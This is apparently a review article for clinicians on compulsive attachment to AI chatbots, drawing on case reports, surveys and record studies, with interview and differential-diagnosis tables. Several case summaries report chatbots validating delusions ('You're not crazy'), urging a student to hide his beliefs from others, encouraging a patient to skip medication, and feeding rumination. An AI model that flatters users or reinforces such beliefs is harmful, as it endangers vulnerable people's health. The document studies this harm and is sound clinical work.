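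Someone who has barely slept for several nights but isn't tired, talks fast and is full of grand plans may be in a manic episode, which can get worse within days. Relatives should seek medical help the same day and tell the doctor when the sleeplessness began, since the person may insist that they have never felt better. If the person chats until four in the morning and is exhausted at breakfast, the problem can wait for an appointment.

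## What the published clinical cases show

In most of the cases psychiatrists have published in detail, the chatbot user had fixed false beliefs or mania. Very few users were dependent on a chatbot without also losing touch with reality, although more families will probably encounter dependence alone.

### Dependence without psychosis

Lin's *ChatGPT Addiction* (2024) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but no earlier addiction. As Vasiliu summarises the case, he gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of an idol he admired and kept adding details through daily role-play. Eventually he had five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress.

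He and his psychiatrist agreed that, instead of quitting, he would replace the five lovers with two characters who were like caring sisters and keep love out of the conversations. He gradually improved over the next ten days.

Attachment researchers could take this as support for their view, since the plan changed the relationship and let him keep chatting. But ten days is a short time, and he may have gone back to the lovers later. The word "addiction" in Lin's title also seems too strong, because giving up five lovers as soon as his doctor suggested it shows a good deal of control.

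The other detailed case is more about control than closeness. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties whose anxiety disorder and depression were fairly well managed. In the summer of 2024 her boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT to make their emails sound professional. Over the next two years she came to use it for about 90% of her work emails, often revising them repeatedly to sound neither "underachieving" nor "over the top". She uploaded a new partner's messages to ask whether he was losing interest. After a break-up, she asked it whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together.

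Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day when her life was uncertain and could go days without it when her life was calm. Sceptics would expect this pattern if her use was a symptom of anxiety. But she also began reaching for it without thinking, and she kept asking it to predict the results of her graduate school applications even though this made her more distressed. A friend would eventually have tired of such questions or pointed out that they weren't helping. She told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers, then asked, "Are you just saying that?"

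Hailey raised the problem herself, during a therapy appointment. She used to write essays easily but now stared at a blank screen. When asked whether she had lost the ability or the confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence. Armstrong reports no major functional impairment and doesn't say what happened to her later. A relative would have had little to notice, because Hailey kept her friends and kept working.

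A third publication, *Adolescent Addiction to Conversational AI* (Riam, Baabouchi and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a journal of case reports but is a review and describes no patients. The review is not very careful, since its references for a 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT include a magazine article from 2023.

### Psychosis or mania

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the clearest example of growing dependence followed by psychosis. The patient was a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She had a two-year-old who kept falling ill, a demanding job to return to, and a husband she found distant.

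About a year before she saw the psychiatrists, she began asking a chatbot occasional questions about her marriage. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She felt understood, and her mood improved. Meanwhile, she talked less to her husband, argued with him more and withdrew from other people.

A chatbot's replies were so close to what one woman wanted her husband to say that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Doctors ruled out drugs and neurological illness as causes. They gave her antipsychotic medication and psychotherapy, helped her sleep, explained how chatbots work and had her use them less. Her symptoms faded over several weeks, but her worries about the marriage remained.

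Treuer and Incze suggest that behavioural addiction is a useful way to understand such cases. The woman's hours with the chatbot grew, but the two authors mention no failed attempt to cut back. They also accept that people who are lonely or becoming psychotic may seek out chatbots, so heavy use could be an early sign of psychosis.

Psychosis can also follow chatbot use within days. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she started using ChatGPT and asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" him. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him, but it also replied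 that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to using ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep on a journey, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and needed another three days in hospital.

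The relapse doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused her illness. Her symptoms returned along with her ChatGPT use, but she had also lost sleep, stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and any of these could have contributed. She relapsed even though ChatGPT was by then running a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate".

Drugs are an even more likely cause in the case Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe in *Machine Madness*. A 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis did freelance work with AI. His father said he was working longer and longer hours and barely sleeping. After a disagreement with his parents, he went to a hotel, felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his AI work, and called the police. Tests supported his father's report that he used cannabis and hormones. He refused admission, did not meet the legal criteria for detention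 and left the next day, so his outcome is unknown.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reaches a similar conclusion about another patient who had taken drugs. It describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

The case of a Danish master's student in his twenties is harder to explain by other causes. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs, though he was under strain from his thesis, illness in his family and an injured foot. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT, asked for a psychological assessment and felt that it knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people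 who didn't understand him.

One man's family noticed on a trip, about eight weeks before he went into hospital, that he was elated and unusually talkative. They took him to a psychiatric emergency department after he contacted several politicians. He mentioned ChatGPT there, but nobody asked more about it, and he kept using it on the ward. He left after five days and never took the antipsychotic he had agreed to take. He later said he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. Seven months after leaving, he was well and working full-time.

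His psychiatrist read the conversations only months afterwards, and they helped settle the diagnosis as mania with psychotic symptoms. The doctors who published his case agree with him that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT. The conversations make this plausible, but stress can also trigger a first manic episode, and nobody can know how he would have coped without a chatbot.

In another case the psychosis came before the dependence. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little, and his parents noticed he was becoming more secretive. He now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". A peer-support worker learned that Noah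 had encouraged him to skip doses of his medication.

The team switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. They told him plainly that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, without arguing about whether Noah was right. He and the team agreed to delete the chat history, limit his chatbot use to brief supervised tasks, and make an in-person group his main support. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he complained that Noah had misled him. The injections may account for most of this improvement. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call their account a "scenario" and a "vignette", so some details may be illustrative.

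*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 publications as clinical cases. They include ethics articles and a 2005 experiment, and fewer than ten describe individual patients or users. One is a series of three autistic males, aged 14, 17 and 30, who used ChatGPT and Character.AI. Between them they had mania, self-harm and withdrawal from family and friends, and one who was intensely attached to a chatbot died by suicide. The series may include Sewell Setzer III, who was also 14 and used Character.AI, in which case it partly repeats a case already known from the courts.

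### What the cases have in common

The table compares the seven people whose cases are described in most detail.

| Person | How use grew | Lost sleep? | Less contact with family or friends? | Earlier mental illness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50 | To about two hours a day; period not reported | Yes | Not reported | Depression |
| Hailey, mid-20s | Over two years, with calm spells | Not reported | No, but she asked ChatGPT instead of people | Anxiety, depression |
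| Software developer, 30 | Over months, to several hours a day | Yes | Yes | None |
| Medical professional, 26 | Within days | Yes, starting before she used it | Not reported | Depression, anxiety, ADHD |
| Freelancer, 41 | Longer and longer hours; period not reported | Yes | Quarrelled with his parents | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety |
| Student, 20s | Over weeks | Mostly no | Not reported | None |
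| Man, 19 | Over weeks, to most evenings | Not reported | Yes | Social anxiety, then psychosis |

Only the software developer clearly showed all three signs that most people would probably expect: chatting later and later into the night, losing sleep and no longer talking to family. Five of the seven people lost sleep or withdrew from others, so both signs are useful, but either can be absent. The student's smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, so a parent checking for late nights would have seen nothing wrong.

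These cases also differed in how sleep loss arose. The developer stayed up to chat, whereas the medical professional was already exhausted when she started chatting. A doctor whose patient has stopped sleeping therefore needs to know whether the late conversations or the sleeplessness began first.

Understanding the technology did not protect these people, so families may be wrong to assume that a relative is too well informed to be taken in. The developer was an IT expert, the medical professional had worked with language models, and the freelancer used AI for a living. Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter.

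In the four cases that name a product, it was ChatGPT, though this may only reflect how many people use it.

None of the seven clearly had compulsive attachment. The 50-year-old man and the 19-year-old had bonds and came to harm, but both managed to change their use with help. Hailey found it hard to stop but seems to have seen ChatGPT as an authority, not a companion. The best descriptions of compulsive attachment still come from users' own posts, such as those Shen and colleagues collected. Doctors have probably seen such people but not published their cases. Until they do, nobody can say from clinical evidence how the condition usually develops or what helps.

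### What psychiatrists see more widely

Surveys and medical records cover many more patients in less detail. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that 408 South Korean psychiatrists and trainees answered in late 2025. Of these, 311 gave a usable answer to at least one open question. One question was about memorable experiences with generative AI in their clinical work.

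Some patients had good experiences with AI. One wrote out their emotions and asked ChatGPT for help organising them, not for comfort, and the psychiatrist saw the symptoms improve. Another came for treatment because an AI had advised it. A third, who had rarely confided in anyone, became more able to talk in treatment after using a chatbot.

The published cases also include one of benefit. *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold* describes a woman who had avoided social situations since adolescence. Her job then required meetings and presentations. She later asked psychiatrists to confirm that her social phobia had partly remitted, and credited ChatGPT's advice for the improvement.

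Other Korean psychiatrists described patients who talked to a chatbot for most of the day or said it understood them better than their families did. One patient took an overdose after a ChatGPT reply described a dose of medication as not high. Another lost trust in their psychiatrist because ChatGPT had suggested a different diagnosis, based only on the symptoms the patient chose to mention.

One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and thought that monitoring this might help to predict relapses. This pattern fits the view that heavy use is often a symptom, though the extra conversations could also have made the relapses worse. Kim and colleagues found that psychiatrists tended to describe limited use as helpful and intensive use as harmful, but this may be because the most unwell patients used chatbots most.

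The survey can't show how common the reported experiences are. Psychiatrists with a striking story had more reason to reply, and psychiatrists asked about memorable events are unlikely to mention routine uses of ChatGPT, such as finding recipes.

The Danish study used medical records, so it did not depend on psychiatrists' memories. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and two researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The main problem was delusions for 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. Other problems, including mania, anxiety and compulsions, affected fewer than five patients each.

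The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

Thirty-eight patients out of nearly 54,000 is about 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the records go back to before ChatGPT's release. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls these patients "the tip of the iceberg". But some of them may not belong in the count, because the notes are only suggestive evidence that a chatbot did harm. Aarhus University says the study does not establish cause. The researchers also sorted patients by psychiatric symptom and had no category for dependence, so someone who could not stop talking to a companion chatbot might appear under anxiety or depression, or not at all.

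Newspapers report an even narrower range of cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a classified outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered could be counted ten times. The paper's summary calls the 61 articles "cases", which could mislead readers because there were only 36 separate cases. Nearly every article with information about legal action mentioned a lawsuit. Only four of the 71 articles discussed another explanation for what happened, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. The collection is useful for learning what the public hears about chatbots, but it is weak evidence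 of what usually happens to their users.

### Why psychosis dominates, and what the cases cannot show

Five of the seven people in the table had psychosis or mania, whereas delusions were the main problem for only 11 of the 38 patients in the Danish records. The groups are small and the researchers chose them differently, but the contrast suggests that psychosis makes up a smaller share of the harm than of the published cases.

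A man who believes that politicians are sending him messages will probably see a psychiatrist within weeks, but the warehouse worker who keeps reinstalling his role-play app may never see one. If he does, the psychiatrist may note only that he is tired and low. Armstrong knew about Hailey's use because Hailey was already in therapy and brought it up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the less obvious harms of chatbots, and says they may come before a crisis.

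Doctors and journals also prefer unusual cases. A delusion about a chatbot is new and dramatic, while a woman who can't write an email without a chatbot's help is easy to overlook. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard asks clinicians to publish cases in which delusions emerged or worsened with chatbot use. This is a sensible way to learn about delusions, but it will make the imbalance in published cases worse.

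Whether clinicians recognise a chatbot's role can also depend on chance. The Danish student's doctors learned how large a part ChatGPT had played only because he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. Without that article, his records would have described him as manic and noted that he had mentioned ChatGPT once.

The published cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar people doctors never saw or never wrote about, or how many heavy users stayed well. Even a large number of cases could be coincidence. If psychosis began in 25 of every 100,000 adults each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would become psychotic within a year. If one in a hundred of them had been chatting for hours a day beforehand, doctors could publish 250 convincing cases without a chatbot having caused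 any of them.

The same calculation can't show that chatbots are harmless. If chatbots caused another 250 cases, doctors could not tell those patients from the first 250 by their stories alone. Doctors would need to know whether psychosis is more common among heavy users than among similar people who rarely use chatbots, and none of these reports or surveys made that comparison.

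## How clinicians can tell it from other causes of withdrawal

When a patient stops seeing his friends, a clinician has to work out why, and compulsive attachment to a chatbot is only one possible reason. The commentary *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) argues that it is far too early to add chatbot-related diagnoses to the psychiatric manuals, but that clinicians should already ask about chatbot use whenever symptoms appear or get worse.

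Nobody has tested a method for telling compulsive attachment from the conditions that resemble it. The best available approach is to take an ordinary psychiatric history and ask about the patient's chatbot use.

### Raising the subject

Clinicians usually have to ask patients about their AI use. Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, found in its own research that most patients don't mention it unprompted. Some are ashamed, but more often it doesn't occur to them that a therapist would want to know.

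Clinicians who ask patients about chatbot use are likely to come across compulsive attachment. In April 2026 more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists received a survey about chatbots, and 1,242 completed it. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 36% had seen patients come to depend on a chatbot to some extent, while 15% had seen patients' thinking become distorted or delusional. These figures don't measure how many patients are dependent, because a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as a psychologist with ten. Psychologists who had seen a problem were probably also more likely to reply.

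*Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026) advises clinicians to ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol. In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?*, Saba suggests telling the patient that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support and then asking, "Have you tried that?" The clinician can then ask what has helped and what hasn't, and offer to discuss risks such as loss of privacy. Saba warns that patients who feel judged won't want to work with the therapist.

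The American Psychological Association (2025) had already warned in a health advisory that people often use general chatbots for mental health care, although their makers didn't build them for that purpose. A later article from the association, which Sentio summarises, recommends much the same opening as Saba does and adds that therapists can invite patients to bring a chatbot's replies to their sessions.

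This advice rests on clinical judgement. It is a good way to start the conversation, but the answers won't distinguish compulsive attachment from other causes of withdrawal. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who used chatbots for such support mainly wanted to manage their emotions and ease acute discomfort. Most of these users would therefore say, as a compulsively attached man might, that ChatGPT calms them down.

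### What more than 100 clinicians missed

In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes a man several months into treatment for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). He says he has stopped going to the weekly support groups that used to help him. He now spends several hours each night talking to a chatbot, and explains, "It understands me better than anyone."

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, and his team sent a similar case to over 100 clinicians and asked how they would respond. Most began with curiosity, as Saba and Weeks recommend, but had no clear idea what to explore. The case included three facts they could follow up: the hours the patient spent with the chatbot, his feeling that it understood him, and the loss of a group that had helped him. Many did not ask basic questions about the hours and pattern of use.

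When a patient says a chatbot "understands me better than anyone," the clinician can easily spend the appointment discussing who has failed to understand him, without asking when he sleeps.

Torous doesn't report how many clinicians missed each question. His team also seems to have used the case to screen applicants for a discussion group on AI, so these clinicians were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

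The discussion group, which included over a dozen psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other professionals from six continents, developed a five-part interview. The table lists the parts, followed by two additions, control and safety.

| Part | What to ask | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and pattern | How often, for how long and at what hours? | Studies, but hours alone are a weak guide |
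| Content | What do you talk about? Do you return to the same topics? | Mostly clinical judgement |
| Function | What do you get from it? How do you feel afterwards? | Surveys that link seeking comfort or company with distress |
| Substitution | Has it replaced people or activities that used to help? | Partly a trial in which texting a person eased loneliness more than a chatbot did |
| The chatbot | Which one? Would you share a conversation? | Clinical judgement and single cases |
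| Control (added) | Have you tried to use it less? What happened? | Gaming specialists' ratings and users' own accounts |
| Safety (added) | Have you talked to it about suicide or self-harm? What did it reply? | Standard practice and one small audit |

The question about control is there because a clinician could go through the original five parts without learning whether the man has ever tried to stop.

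Other interviews have a similar gap. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, suggest questions about AI use, the reasons for it, attachment, reality and risk, and the effect on functioning. One good question about attachment is what it is like for the patient when they can't use AI, but none of the questions covers failed attempts to cut back. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, come closer to filling this gap with a 20-to-30-minute interview that includes a question about how much say the patient has over how long a conversation lasts. Neither team has validated its interview yet.

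The evidence for asking what a person uses AI for is better than for most other parts of the assessment, though it comes from surveys that can't show cause. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not with using it for learning. In another study, young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it to learn and explore were less depressed and anxious.

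Clinicians disagree about how much weight to give the hours a patient spends using AI. Torous treats them as a basic fact that his colleagues overlooked. Zaboski and colleagues record the hours but leave them out of every score, so someone who uses AI all day and has given up nothing for it scores zero for displacement. Leaving the hours out of the scores fits the evidence better, but they are still worth recording. If a patient chats with an AI from midnight until three on work nights, he is losing sleep whatever the reason, and the clinician will want to know in two months whether this has changed.

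A patient's conversations with the AI can be revealing, as the Danish student's were. But *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians to explain that disclosure is voluntary and not to require access to private chats. Clinicians can still ask to see a conversation if the patient is free to refuse, though a patient who picks one to share will probably leave out the most embarrassing ones.

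Asking about suicide is essential, partly because people tell chatbots things they hide from therapists. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes 28 patients in Nigeria, 12 of whom had stress related to AI. Three of the 12 said their suicidal thoughts had got worse after chatbot exchanges that felt like rejection. An audit this small can't show how often that happens, but asking takes only a minute. If the answer is worrying, the patient needs the usual full risk assessment. If the patient has OCD, the clinician also has to distinguish a wish to die from unwanted thoughts of harm, which may horrify a patient who has no such wish.

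### What else could explain the withdrawal

It makes sense to check first for suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania, abuse and dangerous drug use, because they affect what the clinician must do that day. Physical illness comes next, because conditions such as an underactive thyroid can leave someone tired, low and unsociable.

Some patients will arrive with a diagnosis from a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* describes patients who announce that, according to ChatGPT, they have bipolar disorder, and a patient could just as easily report being addicted to ChatGPT on the same basis. The clinician still has to take a history of the symptoms and check for impairment, other illnesses and drugs.

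The table lists eleven possible explanations for withdrawal. Questions marked "clinical judgement" in the last column are based on how clinicians ordinarily recognise the condition, not on research on chatbot users.

| Explanation | What looks the same | What differs | What to ask or look for | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Stays in, sleeps badly, drops hobbies | Little gives pleasure, sometimes not even the chatbot | "What do you still look forward to?" | Surveys for the link; clinical judgement for the question |
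| Social anxiety | Avoids people and prefers typing | Wants company but fears judgement, usually since before the chatbot | "Would you go if you knew nobody would judge you?" | Clinical judgement |
| Autism | Much time alone, one intense interest, distress when the chatbot changes | Social differences date from early childhood; solitude may be restful | Ask a parent what the person was like at four, and what has changed lately | Clinical judgement |
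| ADHD | Loses hours, misses deadlines, goes to bed late | Loses hours to many things, and has done since childhood | "What else makes you lose track of time?" | Clinical judgement |
| OCD with reassurance-seeking | Returns to the chatbot again and again and can't stop | Wants certainty more than company | "How do you know when to stop?" | Users' posts for the pattern; the question is untested |
| Psychosis or mania | Up all night with the chatbot, secretive, cut off | Fixed false beliefs, or very little sleep without tiredness | Ask what the chatbot has revealed that other people don't accept, and how the person feels after a short night | Published cases and standard practice |
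| Substance use | Secretive, unreliable, awake at night | Intoxication, or physical symptoms when the drug wears off | Ask what the person drinks or takes on the nights they chat | Clinical judgement and published cases |
| Bereavement | Withdraws and talks to the chatbot every night | Longs for one person, and began after the death | "Who do you wish you were talking to?" | Clinical judgement |
| Gaming disorder | Nights at a screen, failed attempts to stop | Wants to play, advance or win | "If you could keep the game but lose the character, would you mind?" | Gaming criteria; clinical judgement for the question |
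| Bullying or abuse | Withdraws suddenly, hides the phone, avoids school | Fears a place or a person, and may relax away from them | See the person alone and ask whether anyone is hurting or frightening them | Clinical judgement |
| Ordinary adolescent privacy | Closed door, hidden screen | Still sleeps, studies and sees friends | Ask what they did last weekend, and with whom | Studies showing that secrecy is common; clinical judgement for the question |

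One answer rarely settles the matter, and some of these pairs are much harder to separate than others.

### Reassurance or company

A person with OCD has unwanted thoughts that cause distress (obsessions) and repeats certain acts to relieve it (compulsions). Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. The relief is brief, so the person asks again, and over time the disorder tends to get worse.

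Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsively seeking reassurance from AI, confessing to it, or having it make decisions for them. One writer suspected that friends thought the OCD had improved, when the writer had actually switched from asking them for reassurance to asking ChatGPT. Another found it hard to stop and said it felt like an addiction. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and the sample wasn't random, so the study shows what these compulsions look like but not how common they are.

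To a relative, reassurance-seeking can look just like a bond with a chatbot. In both cases, the person may be on the phone late at night, talk less to friends and get upset when the service is down. Zaboski and colleagues distinguish emotional reliance from reassurance-seeking by what the person wants. Someone who is emotionally reliant goes to the chatbot to vent, be heard or have company, while someone seeking reassurance goes to it to settle a doubt, often rephrasing the question until the answer feels right.

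They find it especially informative to ask how the patient knows when to stop. Someone who uses a chatbot as a tool stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when a certain feeling comes. They don't apply this test to companionship, but it probably helps there too. The widow might say she stops when she has told her Replika about her day. A man who checks whether he could have caught a disease from a door handle might say he stops when he feels sure, but then admit he was back ten minutes later.

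Clinicians can also ask what the person does when the chatbot is unavailable. Someone who wants certainty will often take it from any source. In a case from JMIR Publications, a teenager, Ashton, spent about three hours a day checking his skin for signs of cancer and asked his parents for reassurance several times daily. If a boy like him switched to a chatbot, his parents might think he was getting better, but he would probably go back to them if he lost it. Someone who missed a particular companion, however, would get little comfort from a search engine.

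Habits that predate a patient's chatbot use can also be a clue to the cause. In an interview with Crisis Now, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude recalls a perfectionist patient who, before ChatGPT existed, spent three to four hours planning a business trip. If a patient like him now spends his evenings using a chatbot to compare flights, the clinician should look first at the perfectionism.

The distinction matters because the treatments differ. The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. Zaboski and colleagues suggest extending it to chatbot use. A patient might begin by limiting himself to one question, without rephrasing it, and later make small decisions without asking the chatbot. Nobody has tested these steps.

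A limit of one question would do little for someone who is lonely. A therapist who mistakes OCD for loneliness might encourage the patient to talk to friends instead, and the patient might then ask them for reassurance.

### Depression or attachment

Depression is hard to separate from compulsive attachment because it can cause nearly everything a family would notice, including lost sleep, unanswered messages and abandoned hobbies. It also makes a listener with patience more appealing. Torous adds that chatbots tend to keep a conversation going, so they can prolong rumination, a depressed person's repeated return to the same bleak thoughts. Clinicians therefore have good reason to ask whether the conversations keep returning to the same subject.

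How much someone enjoys talking to a chatbot can help clinicians tell compulsive attachment from depression, but it is an imperfect guide. A woman who lies in bed typing to a chatbot without much interest is more likely to be depressed than attached to it. A man who hurries home to his AI companion and is cheerful while they talk seems less depressed, but these conversations may be the only thing that still excites him, as they were for the Reddit user with the chest pain.

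Clinicians can learn more by seeing how the patient responds to another activity. Therapists often treat depression by helping patients plan activities they used to enjoy. Suppose a patient agrees to spend Saturday afternoon with his cousin. If he goes and feels nothing, depression is the likelier explanation. If he enjoys himself but leaves early to get back to his AI companion, his attachment to it needs attention. This test also relies on clinical judgement, but it is safe and may help him whatever the result.

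### People who have always kept to themselves

Withdrawal means a change, so the clinician needs to compare how the person is now with how they were before. An autistic teenager who spends three hours a night on stories with one AI character may be as contented as he was last year, when he spent those hours on railway timetables. He hasn't withdrawn from anyone, but it would be more worrying if he had also stopped going to his railway club.

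Many autistic people dislike unexpected change of any kind, so an autistic person's distress when an update changes the chatbot may not come from attachment to it. The clinician could ask whether other changes, such as a new bus route, upset the person as much. If they do, the distress is weak evidence of a strong bond. But autistic people can form strong bonds with chatbots, as one of the published cases showed.

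People with social anxiety usually want the company they avoid. A chatbot can help them rehearse conversations, or it can make avoidance comfortable enough to continue. The clinician can find out which by asking about the last conversation they practised and whether they then had it with the real person. Somebody who practises every night for a month and never has the real conversation probably needs treatment for the anxiety, and may also need help to use the chatbot less.

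### A figure of speech or a fixed belief

An attached person may talk about a chatbot as if it had feelings. Zaboski and colleagues ignore metaphors, such as saying the chatbot gets annoyed, and habits, such as saying "please". They give more weight to someone apologising to the chatbot to repair harm, though even that is far from a delusion.

One suggestion is to ask the patient what they would think if someone pointed out that the chatbot is a language model predicting text. A widow attached to her chatbot would probably say she knows this and likes it anyway. A patient who says this is only what the company wants people to believe needs a careful assessment the same day, particularly if he thinks the chatbot has singled him out.

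Compulsive attachment is hardest to tell from psychosis early on, when someone who is becoming psychotic may seem only absorbed and private. Treuer and Incze recommend asking about sleep, lost contact with people and unusual beliefs involving technology. If the picture is unclear, a second appointment within days is safer than a review in three months, because the beliefs may harden or fade in the meantime.

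A clinician who finds psychosis should diagnose it in the usual way and note the chatbot's part in it. In a survey by the Society of Digital Psychiatry, most members rejected "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnosis but took the concern seriously.

### Privacy, bullying and abuse

Teenagers need some time alone with the clinician, who should first explain what will stay confidential and what can't. Secrecy towards parents is a weak sign, as the surveys of young people suggested. Zaboski and colleagues leave ordinary privacy habits out of their rating of concealment.

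Fear is a stronger sign that the withdrawal has another cause. If a boy's stomach hurts every Sunday evening, or he goes quiet when a particular uncle is mentioned, the clinician should ask about school and home before asking any more about the app. The adult who brings a child in may be the one hurting them, and the child may have told the chatbot about the abuse. This is a strong reason not to ask a parent to collect the child's chats. Once a child reports abuse, child protection comes before questions about chatbots.

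### When someone has more than one problem

These explanations often occur together, as bereavement, sleep loss and psychosis did for the medical professional whom Pierre and colleagues describe. Finding depression therefore does not rule out compulsive attachment, and treating one may not resolve the other. Armstrong's patient Hailey, for example, came to rely on ChatGPT while treatment was keeping her anxiety and depression fairly well under control.

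Nadkarni, Faust, Matta and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, show that a single appointment can be misleading. They describe Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal with an anxiety disorder, who began talking to a chatbot about stress at work and came to depend on it throughout the day. Her doctor measured her symptoms with two standard questionnaires.

| Appointment | Anxiety (GAD-7, maximum 21) | Depression (PHQ-9, maximum 27) |
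|---|---|---|
| Around the time she started using the chatbot | 16 | 14 |
| Six months later | 8 | 6 |
| Nine months later | 18 | 14 |

At six months she said the chatbot helped her to reframe negative thoughts. By nine months her work had become more stressful, and she noticed that the chatbot mostly echoed her own words, which sometimes fed her rumination. She also felt more isolated from the peers she used to turn to. Stress at work could explain much of the rumination and isolation. A doctor who saw her only at six months would have called the chatbot a success, but might have blamed it for everything if that single visit had been at nine months.

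Ms A and her doctor agreed to raise the dose of her antidepressant, and she began looking seriously for a therapist. The account ends there, so it doesn't show whether she used the chatbot less once her mood improved.

When a patient with depression or anxiety is also trying to cut back on a chatbot, the clinician should treat the depression or anxiety straight away and keep separate notes on her mood and her attempts to cut back. If her mood recovers but she still can't stop using the chatbot at night, the use needs its own treatment. If she gives it up and stays miserable, the depression needs more attention.

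No trials have tested a treatment for compulsive attachment. Psychiatric Times suggests borrowing from the treatment of other behavioural addictions, and Treuer and Incze suggest reducing use gradually. A reasonable first goal is the American Psychological Association's advice to limit use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or time with others. Zaboski and colleagues warn against taking away uses that help. For example, a patient who can finally answer his emails because a chatbot drafts them should be able to keep doing so while he stops asking it whether he is a bad person.

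*How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* advises clinicians to find out whether a chatbot supplements care or replaces it. It describes replacement as unsuitable for anyone with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance use. Before such patients lose a chatbot they rely on, they need a person they can reach in a crisis.

### The man who left his support group

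From what Torous's patient has said, his clinician has good reason to suspect a bond and knows that the patient has given up something that helped. The clinician can't yet call it compulsive attachment without knowing whether he has tried to stop, what he talks about, and whether he left the group before the long nights began. Reassurance-seeking is the first thing to check because he has OCD, but his answers could fit several explanations.

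| What he might say | What it suggests | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| "I ask if I hit someone on the drive home until I feel sure I didn't." | Reassurance-seeking | Add the chatbot to his treatment for OCD |
| "I tell it about my day. I've deleted it twice and been back by midnight." | Compulsive attachment | Agree a gradual reduction and rebuild contact with people |
| "I cried at the group and couldn't face them again." | Shame or social anxiety | Help him to return, or find another group |
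| "Nothing seems worth going to." | Depression | Assess his mood and risk of suicide, and start treatment |
| "It told me why the group was watching me." | Possible psychosis | Arrange a full assessment that day |

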